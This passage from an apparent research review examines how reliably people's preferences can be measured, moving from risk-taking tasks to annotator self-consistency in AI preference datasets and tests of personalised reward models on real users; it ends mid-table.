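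*Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* (Palminteri and Chevallier, 2018) offers two explanations. The tasks may be poor instruments, or they may accurately measure an attitude that changes with mood, arousal and time of day. Questionnaires would look stable in either case, because they ask people how they generally are. Palminteri and Chevallier also warn that self-reports may agree with reported behaviour partly because people want to present a coherent image of themselves. They recommend checking both kinds of measure against objective evidence, such as medical records.

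A larger analysis suggests, though not conclusively, that the tasks are poor instruments. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 risk measures from 579,114 people. They separated random error from lasting change and estimated reliability at 0.61 for self-reported willingness, 0.60 for reported behaviour and only 0.25 for choice tasks. The time between tests also mattered less for the tasks than for the other measures, which is evidence against a slow drift in attitudes. The analysis can't rule out attitudes that change from day to day, because it would count those changes as random error.

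These findings don't show that developers should replace comparisons with self-reports. A person's general self-description can stay the same every year without showing how much money they would give up to avoid a risk. The tasks in these studies also differ from each other far more than two sets of response pairs would.

### Strong averages and weak individuals

A task can produce a large, dependable average effect and still measure individuals badly. Suppose 100 people each make 20 choices in two tasks.

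| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of safe choices | 80% | 55% |
| True spread between people (standard deviation) | 5 points | 20 points |
| Distance of average from 50%, in standard errors | 29 | 2.2 |
| Reliability of individual scores | 0.24 | 0.79 |

In Task 1, nearly everyone prefers safer gambles to about the same degree. The average preference is clear, but most of the differences between people's scores come from chance. In Task 2, people differ widely, so it is easier to tell individuals apart but harder to estimate the average.

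Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, made this argument about laboratory tasks. One example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and are slower if the word names a different colour. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that researchers may have favoured such tasks because people differ little on them, which makes the average effect easy to reproduce. According to *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025), low reliability in individual scores also makes differences between groups harder to detect.

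It is unclear how much this explains the tasks' poor results. In Frey and colleagues' data, task scores varied between people about as much as self-reports did, relative to the average score on each measure. But that variation includes measurement error, so the true differences between people could still be smaller on the tasks.

Better task design can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that modified tasks gave reliable individual estimates in under 100 trials. For value profiles, the equivalent is to drop pairs that almost everyone answers the same way, such as the easy kidney comparisons.

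### Ambiguity and the limits of repetition

Preferences that people rarely express may be even harder to measure. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, studied how people choose when the chance of winning is uncertain. In one option, two forecasters agreed that the chance was somewhere between 30 and 70 percent, which is called ambiguity. In the second option, the forecasters disagreed, with one saying 30 percent and the other 70 percent.

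Participants chose directly between the two options, then made a series of choices to find a guaranteed sum worth as much to them as each option, and another series to find a precise chance of winning that was just as good. They did this again nine days later. A further experiment used seven versions of each question, with wider and narrower ranges, and averaged the answers. The last column gives the figures from the Spearman-Brown formula, which assume that averaging removed all the independent error it should.

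| Measure | Retest correlation, one version | Average of seven versions | Spearman-Brown prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent certain sum | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Equivalent precise chance | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Direct choice | 0.26 | 0.31 to 0.33 | 0.71 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that repetition can reduce the problem. That conclusion is reasonable for the precise chance, but repetition had almost no effect on direct choices.

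Many people seem to have settled on one answer in the first session and a different one in the second, rather than answering at random. If everyone had the same leaning and answered each version independently, the share of choices for ambiguity would have varied between people with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. In the first session, the standard deviation was 32 points for gambles and 36 for medical decisions. That implies a reliability of roughly 0.8 within the session, yet scores nine days apart correlated at only about 0.3.

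One would expect this result if preferences are constructed. It is also a strong reason to be cautious about split-half reliability, which would have made these scores look good enough for research. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) similarly finds that more trials improve reliability but that some tasks may need more than one session.

In other retests, too, attitudes to ambiguity were less stable than attitudes to ordinary risk. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Duersch and colleagues in which 57 percent of people kept the same attitude to ambiguity over two months, compared with 85 percent for risk. In another, by Xu and colleagues, retest correlations were 0.29 to 0.32 for ambiguity and 0.46 to 0.61 for risk.

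### Patience

Preferences between money now and more money later are much steadier, even though researchers often measure them with the same kind of forced choice. Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, gave 181 people three tests twice in one session, and 93 of them took the tests again a month later. One test had seven choices, such as $54 today or $55 later. Another had 20 adaptive choices, and the third asked people to name the later sum that would make the two options equally attractive. Repeat scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.91 within the session and 0.72 to 0.82 after a month.

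Retests after longer intervals give broadly similar results. Arfer and Luhmann cite Kirby, who found a correlation of 0.71 over a year, and Meier and Sprenger, who found that people made the same choice 73 percent of the time a year later.

So a handful of choices can give a fairly reliable score if they measure only one thing and people differ widely on it. By the sample-size formula, seven comparisons can reach a reliability of 0.8 only if a weight's standard deviation across people is at least 1.5, three times the value in the moderate case used earlier. The seven-choice test repeated identical questions, so people's memory of their earlier answers may have raised its measured reliability, but the adaptive test usually used new questions and was about as reliable after a month.

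The scores were reliable, but they were not useful for predicting behaviour. Guessing that nobody used tobacco was right for 76 percent of participants, and predictions based on the tests were right for 75 or 76 percent. The tests were no better at predicting who was overweight, gambled or paid credit cards late. Arfer and Luhmann then analysed a survey of 7,127 Americans that included two questions about patience. The answers were significantly related to many of 40 outcomes, including health insurance and dental visits, but they still predicted individual behaviour poorly.

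## Whether annotators agree with themselves when rating AI responses

AI developers pay annotators to rate or compare a model's responses, but usually show each annotator a given response only once, whereas researchers who study choices between gambles often repeat their questions. Many developers give the same responses to several annotators and publish how often the annotators agree with each other, but that figure doesn't measure how consistent any one annotator is.

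### Agreement with other people

The rate at which two annotators agree with each other doesn't show how consistent each one is. Suppose they choose the same response in 58 percent of pairs. They may have firm but different tastes, in which case each would repeat every choice if asked again. Or they may favor the same response in every pair but each choose it only 70 percent of the time, in which case each would match their own earlier choice in just 58 percent of pairs.

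Across a whole group, the two kinds of agreement are related. If p is a person's chance of picking the first response in a certain pair, and all answers are independent, then

average retest agreement = agreement between people + 2 × variance of p across people

On average, then, annotators agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other. If they agree with each other on 95 percent of pairs, most of them must usually make the same choice when they see a pair again. But on the contested pairs that distinguish Maya from Tom, agreement between people is near 50 percent, so average retest agreement could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent.

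*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that annotators can be consistent with themselves even when they often disagree with each other. They rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was modest, at 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But individual annotators' ratings were highly stable when they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Because the study measured judgments of similarity, it doesn't show that people's preferences are equally stable.

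Some methods infer an annotator's reliability from disagreement with others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has one hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Their method estimates these preferences from everyone's votes, scores annotators by how often they match the estimates, then estimates again with more weight on the high scorers. If Maya is the only annotator who likes very cautious responses, she will score badly even if she would repeat every choice. This scoring is reasonable for training one model for everybody, but it would be a misleading measure of whether Maya's own profile is reliable.

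### PRISM and PluriHarms

Two public datasets allow a partial test, because the same people rated several similar items.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 100 |
| What they rated | Responses in their own chatbot conversations | Prompts that someone might send to a chatbot |
| Scale | 1 ("terrible") to 100 ("perfect") | 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm) |
| Ratings per person | About 46 on average | 150 |
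| All ratings | 68,371 | 15,000 |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked each participant to hold six conversations with AI models, two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt. Participants rated each answer on a slider that didn't display the number, then continued with the model they rated highest, which gave two responses at every later turn. The whole task took 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider so that people could express how strongly they preferred a response, but acknowledge that it adds noise within each person's ratings.

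In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had every participant rate the same 150 prompts. A language model had taken thousands of requests and written 11 versions of each, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. A program then selected a varied set with at most two versions of any request. Most of the selected prompts are borderline cases, with 64 percent coming from the three middle levels of harm.

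### Similar items with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched both datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with a model that turns text into a list of numbers and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
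| Median annotator's rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In PluriHarms, the overall rate of inconsistent pairs is close to the median annotator's rate, but in PRISM the median annotator's rate is nearly three times the overall rate. The two PRISM figures probably come from different sets of pairs, though the gap could also arise if a few consistent annotators contributed most of the pairs. An appendix also reports 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9 percent were inconsistent, close to the median annotator's rate. The average difference that Ghafouri and colleagues give for PRISM, 23.7 points, also suggests that they used the larger set. For the 683 pairs to have that average, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by more than 60 points on average.

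The larger pool probably isn't evidence of inconsistency. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four answers to an opening prompt make six pairs, so the opening turns alone contain up to 48,000 pairs of different responses to the same prompt. If these pairs make up most of the pool, the 56.4 percent mainly reflects how often people gave different scores to different answers, which PRISM was meant to record.

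The 19.9 percent is better evidence, but many of those pairs weren't identical either. The prompts were the same in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the responses were also the same in only 65. In the rest, a person may have had a reason to prefer one wording.

PluriHarms contains no identical prompts, and its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judge that in four of these pairs, the two prompts deserve different scores. In one such pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. These four pairs supply 392 of the 673 observations, so many of the differences of 15 points or more may be reasonable.

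The other three pairs make the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5 percent. One annotator scored two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving 100 to one and 0 to the other. But the average score fell from 80 to 65 between those versions, so the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction. Annotators may have read the prompts as different requests, since only one mentions ignoring alarms.

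The choice of threshold also matters. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. If such changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, 32 percent of them exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however small the changes are overall.

A changed score also need not reverse a choice. If Maya gives two responses 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Tuesday, both scores have changed by 20 points but she still prefers the first. Suppose the 19.9 percent were entirely due to independent, normally distributed errors. Each score would then have an error of about 8 points, and her choice would depend on how far apart the responses really were:

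| True difference in score | Chance of choosing the usual response |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 96% |
| 10 points | 80% |
| 5 points | 67% |

Kirk and colleagues count scores within 5 points of each other as a tie when they rank models, which seems sensible given these figures.

### Forty-four identical items

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 with the same prompt, response and model. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted these cases by likely cause.

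| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about burying a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

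These percentages describe the causes of inconsistency, not how common it is, because the sample includes only the 44 cases in which someone gave an identical item two different scores. Non-attitudes account for 57 percent of those cases, but the table doesn't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

The sorting also rests on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, how many criteria were relevant and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of such a preference, and a constructed preference if there were good arguments for both a high and a low score. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern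 as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they used the type of content to assign cases to those categories. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

Some cases may have a more mundane explanation in PRISM's design. After the opening turn, participants saw two responses from the same model together. A "thank you" can easily produce the same reply twice, so some of the identical responses were probably on screen at the same time. A participant scoring two copies of the same reply might have moved one slider and ignored the other. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Even ratings made separately were usually minutes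 apart, so we can't tell from them whether preferences last for weeks.

Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, so the evidence is thinnest for the kind of instability that matters most. Instability about greetings matters less because a developer can leave them out of a value profile.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Inconsistent ratings would matter less if their errors cancelled out across people. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't, based on a different measure of inconsistency in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed

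inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected for random prompts

Annotators with below-average ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the others did, and the correlation between the ratio and an annotator's average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers then drew groups of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, meaning a score above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

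Ghafouri and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, writing that removing inconsistent annotators reverses 18.6 percent of verdicts. They seem to have added the two results together, since 17 and 11 make 28, or 18.7 percent of 150. Some verdicts would also change if the researchers used a random half of the annotators, because so many prompts are borderline. A comparison with random halves would show how much of the 11 percent is due to inconsistency.

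The ratio partly measures how much people judge by topic instead of by detail, because it compares their scores on different prompts rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts on the same theme that differ in how harmful they are. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at 70 gets a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one gets a higher ratio, even if they would repeat every score. Discarding the second person as unreliable would be a mistake.

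Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio. In the fitted model, differences between people account for about 11 percent of the variance those traits don't explain, and differences between themes account for about half. This suggests that developers can't solve the problem by finding a better type of annotator, and that a person may be consistent on one topic but not on another.

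### Better noise models and inattention

If inconsistency is just noise, a more flexible model could allow for it, for example by giving each annotator a noise level and each item a difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an absent preference needs different treatment from a wording effect, and that the inconsistency is directional, because less consistent people give lower harm ratings. But a model can represent a directional effect too, by giving each annotator a level of strictness. The stronger objection is that such models can't recover a view the person doesn't have, whatever the direction of the errors.

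Another explanation is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on content and wording. This makes pure carelessness unlikely, but someone can pass a few checks and still skim later responses. Inattention would also cause more inconsistency on greetings, where there is little to read and no obvious reason to care. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the same items with a "no opinion" option and record how long people spend on each one.

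### The same pair of responses twice

The most direct evidence would come from asking the same people to choose between the same two responses on different days. Very few published datasets include such retests, and they are small.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied the choices most like those that would go into a value profile. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer came from a model with access to personal information about the participant, and the other from the same model without it. Participants could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

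| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With only two possible answers, 68 percent retest agreement would mean a response stability of about 80 percent. The true figure may be higher, because switching to "about the same" counts as a mismatch here even though it isn't a reversal. On the other hand, the researchers selected pairs with substantial differences, which should have made the choices easier.

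Stronger preferences seem to be more stable, as any random utility model predicts, but with so few comparisons the gap between 73.9 and 58.6 percent could be chance. Even the overall agreement rate has a standard error of at least 5 points. It is still lower than the 76 to 86 percent found in two-option health surveys repeated after a few weeks or months, even though the interval here was only three days.

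*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, includes an accidental retest of one person. An annotator who was predicting how other people had judged their conversations also received one of the annotator's own conversations from weeks earlier. The annotator matched 60 percent of their own pairwise choices in that conversation, and an average of 64 percent of other people's choices across six conversations. Having made the choices gave the annotator no advantage in reproducing them, though one person and one conversation can't support a general conclusion.

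### Self-consistency monitoring

A developer could collect such data routinely by adding duplicates to each person's questions and counting how often the answers match. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, call this self-consistency monitoring. In their model, an annotator considers a share η of the questions carefully and answers the rest by tossing a coin. Careful answers to the same question still differ with probability δ/2. Adding the two cases together gives

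chance of a match = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If Maya is careful 90 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, her answers should match 90.5 percent of the time.

The usual alternative to duplicates is to have an expert check a sample of an annotator's work. But disagreeing with an expert isn't an error when there is no correct answer. Suppose that people, including the expert, choose the first response in a pair 75 percent of the time. A careful annotator would match the expert 62.5 percent of the time, and someone answering at random would match 50 percent of the time, a gap of 12.5 points. With duplicates and δ = 0.1, a careful annotator would match their own answers 95 percent of the time, which widens the gap to 45 points. Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of four public preference datasets, expert checks would need 100 to 500 samples per annotator to work reasonably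 well.

This advantage depends on δ being small, so each person must answer consistently even when the population is divided. If the 75 percent is Maya's own probability of choosing one response, her careful answers will match only 62.5 percent of the time, and duplicates are no more informative than the expert. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be fairly small for careful annotators. But if the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were all fully careful, their 68 percent self-agreement would imply a δ of 0.64.

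The formula also contains only the product η(1 − δ), so matches can't distinguish an annotator who is careless on a fifth of the questions from one who is always careful but undecided. An annotator whose duplicate questions happen to be close calls will look careless too. A high score doesn't prove careful judgement, because a person who always picks the longer response will match every time. Paying bonuses for consistency may encourage such shortcuts.

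### What ten repeated items can show

Suppose Maya's response stability is 85 percent, so that two of her answers to the same question match 74.5 percent of the time. With n repeated pairs, the standard error of her measured retest agreement is

√(0.745 × 0.255 / n)

For ten repeated pairs, the standard error is 14 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin is about 27 points either way. If eight of an annotator's ten answers match her earlier ones, an exact 95 percent interval for her true agreement runs from 44 to 97 percent, so she could be almost perfectly consistent or choosing at random.

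The developer might only want to identify people who answer at random. The table shows how often a simple cut-off would misclassify people if everyone is either like Maya or answers at random.

| Repeated pairs | Reject someone with at most | People like Maya rejected | Coin-tossers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 matches | 24% | 17% |
| 20 | 12 matches | 11% | 13% |
| 50 | 31 matches | 3% | 3% |

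Ten repeats are therefore too few to accept or reject an individual annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20, which still leaves a margin of error of about 20 points. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset of the actions people consider appropriate for a robot, repeats 20 of 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to the answers of participants who are more consistent. Each scenario offers several possible actions, so a repeat provides more information than a single pairwise choice, but weights based on so few scenarios can still contain considerable error.

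Ten repeats per person are much more useful for estimating a group's consistency than an individual's. With ten from each of 100 people, the margin of error on average retest agreement falls to about 3 percentage points. A developer could use that average to decide how many comparisons a typical profile needs, then ask for more repeats only from people whose answers look unusual.

Getting enough repeated items to measure self-agreement adds proportionally more work when each person rates fewer items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and gives 100 repeats per person. For a value profile based on 40 comparisons, repeating 5 percent gives only two repeats, and getting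 20 would make the questionnaire 50 percent longer.

A repeated comparison still adds to the profile if Maya considers the pair afresh, though it only provides information about her weights for the combination of features in that pair. If she answers from memory, the repeat adds nothing. In that case, with moderate differences in taste, using ten of 50 comparisons as repeats would lower the highest possible reliability from 0.76 to 0.71. Memory would also make her look more consistent than she is, which is a reason to save the repeats for another day. For high-stakes datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 20 to 30 percent of the items after one or two weeks.

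## Personalised models tested on real people

Asking a person the same questions again shows how consistent their answers are. To learn whether a profile built from those answers is useful, researchers have to fit it to some of a real person's choices and test it on others.

The result depends on what researchers compare the profile with. Maya's profile might beat a generic chatbot answer just because most people find that answer dull. Beating the population's average profile would show that personalising is worthwhile, and beating Tom's profile would show that hers contains information about her in particular. A profile can beat another person's and still lose to the average. With ten comparisons and moderate differences in taste, for example, Maya's unshrunken profile describes her less accurately than the average profile does, but more accurately than Tom's would.

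### Returning after 22 months

The experiment in *PRISM-X* comes closest to the way a developer would use a value profile. In late 2023, 1,500 people rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset, giving about 46 ratings each. Pairing the response they liked best at each turn with the others gives about 27 comparisons per person. About 22 months later, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, returned to try models trained on those ratings.

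The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The pooled version learned from everyone's preferences without any record of whose they were. The personalised version also received an identifier for each participant and learned ten weights for that person, which determine a short set of vectors placed before every prompt. The third model was Llama without fine-tuning, and the fourth was Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt. For some participants the description contained only demographic details, and for others it included GPT-4o's summary of their past choices.

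Each participant completed four trials on different kinds of topic. They wrote a prompt, saw one unlabelled response from each model and picked a favourite. Then they talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for each.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with Llama | Weekly price compared with Llama |
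|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Llama | 22.0% | 0 | $0 |
| Llama with a description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone achieved three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. The fitted choice model implies that participants choosing only between the pooled and personalised responses would have picked the personalised one about 53 percent of the time. That advantage narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The final rankings showed no significant difference between the two models, although the 1.5-point gap in ratings was significant.

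Even this small advantage may not come from learning individual tastes. Participants rated how likely each model was to know their preferences, and the personalised model scored only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. It was also the most specific, flattering and friendly of the four models, and participants tended to favour all three traits, so it may have learned a slightly better style for everybody. Its advantage over Llama remained after the researchers allowed for response length, and they take this as a sign that individual profiles add something. But a comparison with Llama can't separate individual tastes from shared ones.

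A better check would give participants the same personalised model with another person's profile, or with the generic profile it also learned. The experiment did neither. If participants chose directly between two responses, researchers would need about 2,200 choices to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true preference of 53 percent. The experiment's 530 participants completed 2,120 trials, which is almost enough. However, four trials per person are too few to identify which participants benefited.

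The gain may be small for several reasons. People may mostly want the same things from a chatbot. The pooled model may also personalise indirectly, since people with different tastes tend to ask about different subjects. Finally, 27 comparisons are few, and as a rough guide they allow a reliability of at most 0.63 when tastes differ moderately, even if nobody's tastes change in the following 22 months.

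There is some evidence that people's wishes were stable. When shown the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written in 2023, 92 percent of participants agreed that these still represented their preferences, though 47 percent edited the text when invited to. This isn't a retest in the usual sense, because agreeing with one's own words is much easier than producing them again.

Written descriptions may be more useful than their poor result suggests, because the models given them wrote the shortest first responses. These averaged 262 characters, against 306 for Llama and 355 for the fine-tuned models, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Summaries of past choices did appear to help. Participants rated models given a summary 59 on average, compared with 52 for models given only demographic details.

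### Agreement between a person's ratings and rankings

The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. To judge how well it did, they measured how consistent the participants themselves were. They ordered the four models by each participant's ratings and compared that order with the ranking the same person gave in the same trial.

| Compared with a participant's ranking | Same favourite | Average Kendall's tau |
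|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Chance | 25% | 0 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.57 means that people put about 79 percent of pairs in the same order both times. GPT-4o, simulating these users, chose the same order as they did for about 61 percent of pairs when it read their conversations and 56 percent when it held its own conversations. It did much better at ranking the models for the whole group, but when it read the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. A developer relying on that ranking would have concluded that the pooled model was better, although the real users ranked the personalised model higher.

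This baseline is useful for judging simulated users, but it isn't a retest. Participants gave the rating and the ranking in the same sitting, about the same conversations, so memory probably raised the agreement between them, though the different question formats may have lowered it. The baseline also isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy, because the best possible accuracy is higher than retest agreement.

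Agreement also depends on what counts as a preference. Participants' explicit choices and ratings matched behavioural signals, such as which model they messaged first, only about 30 to 39 percent of the time.

### Volunteers who beat the generic answer

A small study by Shenfeld and colleagues seems more encouraging. They tested PReF, a method that infers a new user's weights on shared scoring functions. The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF chose the first 15 pairs adaptively and inferred eight weights from the answers. The other 15 pairs were for testing.

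Each test pair consisted of GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a personalised revision of it. To produce the revision, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the answer in many styles, then picked the version that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. The personalised version won 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 57 to 77 percent.

The volunteers preferred the revised answers on average, but this doesn't show that the profiles captured differences between them. If every volunteer liked concise, confident answers and chose them over GPT-4o's ordinary ones two thirds of the time, PReF would learn roughly the same weights for all 28 people and still win 67 percent of the comparisons. This is a real possibility in such a similar group, especially since PReF learned its scoring functions from simulated users with simple preferences about style. To rule it out, the researchers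 could have included revisions chosen with another volunteer's weights.

The results for any one volunteer are also very uncertain. If someone has a 67 percent chance of choosing the personalised response, the standard error of their score over 15 comparisons is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 15) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. For a volunteer who chose the personalised response 10 times out of 15, an exact 95 percent interval runs from 38 to 88 percent. PReF may have worked very well for this person or made their answers worse.

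Some of the differences between volunteers seem to be real. If all 28 had the same 67 percent chance of preferring the personalised response, the interval around the group's average would be about 4.5 points either way, but the published interval is more than twice as wide. If the researchers calculated it from the volunteers' individual scores, its width implies that true win rates varied between people with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Shenfeld and colleagues report that some volunteers almost always preferred the personalised response while others were close to indifferent, and suggest that the scoring functions may not have covered what the indifferent volunteers cared about. But a single popular style that some people love and others barely notice would produce the same pattern.

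### Own profile against a stranger's

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared two predictions of each person's choices, one from a profile fitted to that person and one from a profile fitted to a randomly chosen other person.

Comparing predictions from a person's own profile with predictions from someone else's is the right control because the model and fitting method stay the same, and only the person whose answers were used to build the profile changes. If nearly everyone prefers clear answers, both profiles will predict that, so the shared preference won't create a gap between them. A gap remains only if the profile contains something specific to the person.

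Their method splits each person's weights in two:

personal weights = population weights + individual deviation

The weights apply to eight shared directions in the internal representations of a public reward model. Setting a person's deviation to zero gives the average profile, so the researchers could test the individual part separately.

The data came from two datasets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM covered 1,029 people, with about 15 comparisons per person for fitting and another 15 for testing. The 200 users selected from Community Alignment had a median of 225 comparisons each, of which about 135 were used for fitting.

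On both datasets, people's own profiles predicted their choices no better than strangers' profiles. With synthetic users who had strong, conflicting tastes, the same method's predictions were about 40 percentage points better with users' own profiles than with strangers'. On Community Alignment, removing the individual deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers then fitted profiles for 60 Community Alignment users whose choices they had not used to learn the shared directions or population weights. The original reward model predicted 63.8 percent of these users' choices correctly.

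| Comparisons from each new user | Own profile | Population profile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| 10 | 65.5% | 66.6% |
| 25 | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| 50 | 66.1% | 66.6% |

Fitting to the new user's answers never improved the predictions. With five or ten comparisons, it seems to have made them slightly worse, although the differences are about the size of the variation between runs. More data reduced the harm.

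Shrinkage doesn't seem to explain the lack of gain, which persisted when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty on individual deviations. There was also no gain among the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. If tastes differed moderately, 135 comparisons would allow a reliability of up to 0.89, so too little data is a poor explanation for the Community Alignment result. It seems more likely that people differ less than that on what the reward model measures, or that they differ on things it doesn't measure.

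The method can detect strong, opposite tastes, but it could still miss weaker ones. In one check, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, with one group of users wanting more of some quality and another wanting less of it. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent with the same small number of comparisons per person. They say their results concern what this method can recover and don't prove that individual preferences are absent. They also tested only one reward model.

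The same researchers found a formatting error in the released code for LoRe, an earlier method that also gives each user weights on shared directions. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, which left stray brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses. A model could therefore pick the winner without learning anything about preferences. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from about 98 percent to 59 percent when the researchers corrected the formatting. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected the published results. A comparison with a stranger's profile would have exposed the error, because that profile would have predicted the winners just as well.

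### Models that read a person's past choices

A fixed set of weights may be too simple. Maya might want brief answers about cooking and long ones about her health, which a single weight for brevity can't represent. Some newer methods instead give a language model the text of a person's past choices and have it infer the person's preferences for a new question.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to guess why a person made each choice. The method keeps the explanations that help predict the person's other choices and turns them into a short description, called a persona. The final prompt contains this persona and a few of the person's most informative past choices.

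They tested it on users from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that seemed open to personal taste, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges often disagreed. The median user had 22 comparisons in PRISM and seven in Chatbot Arena. The figures below are for Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model.

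| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no personal information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, not personal | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

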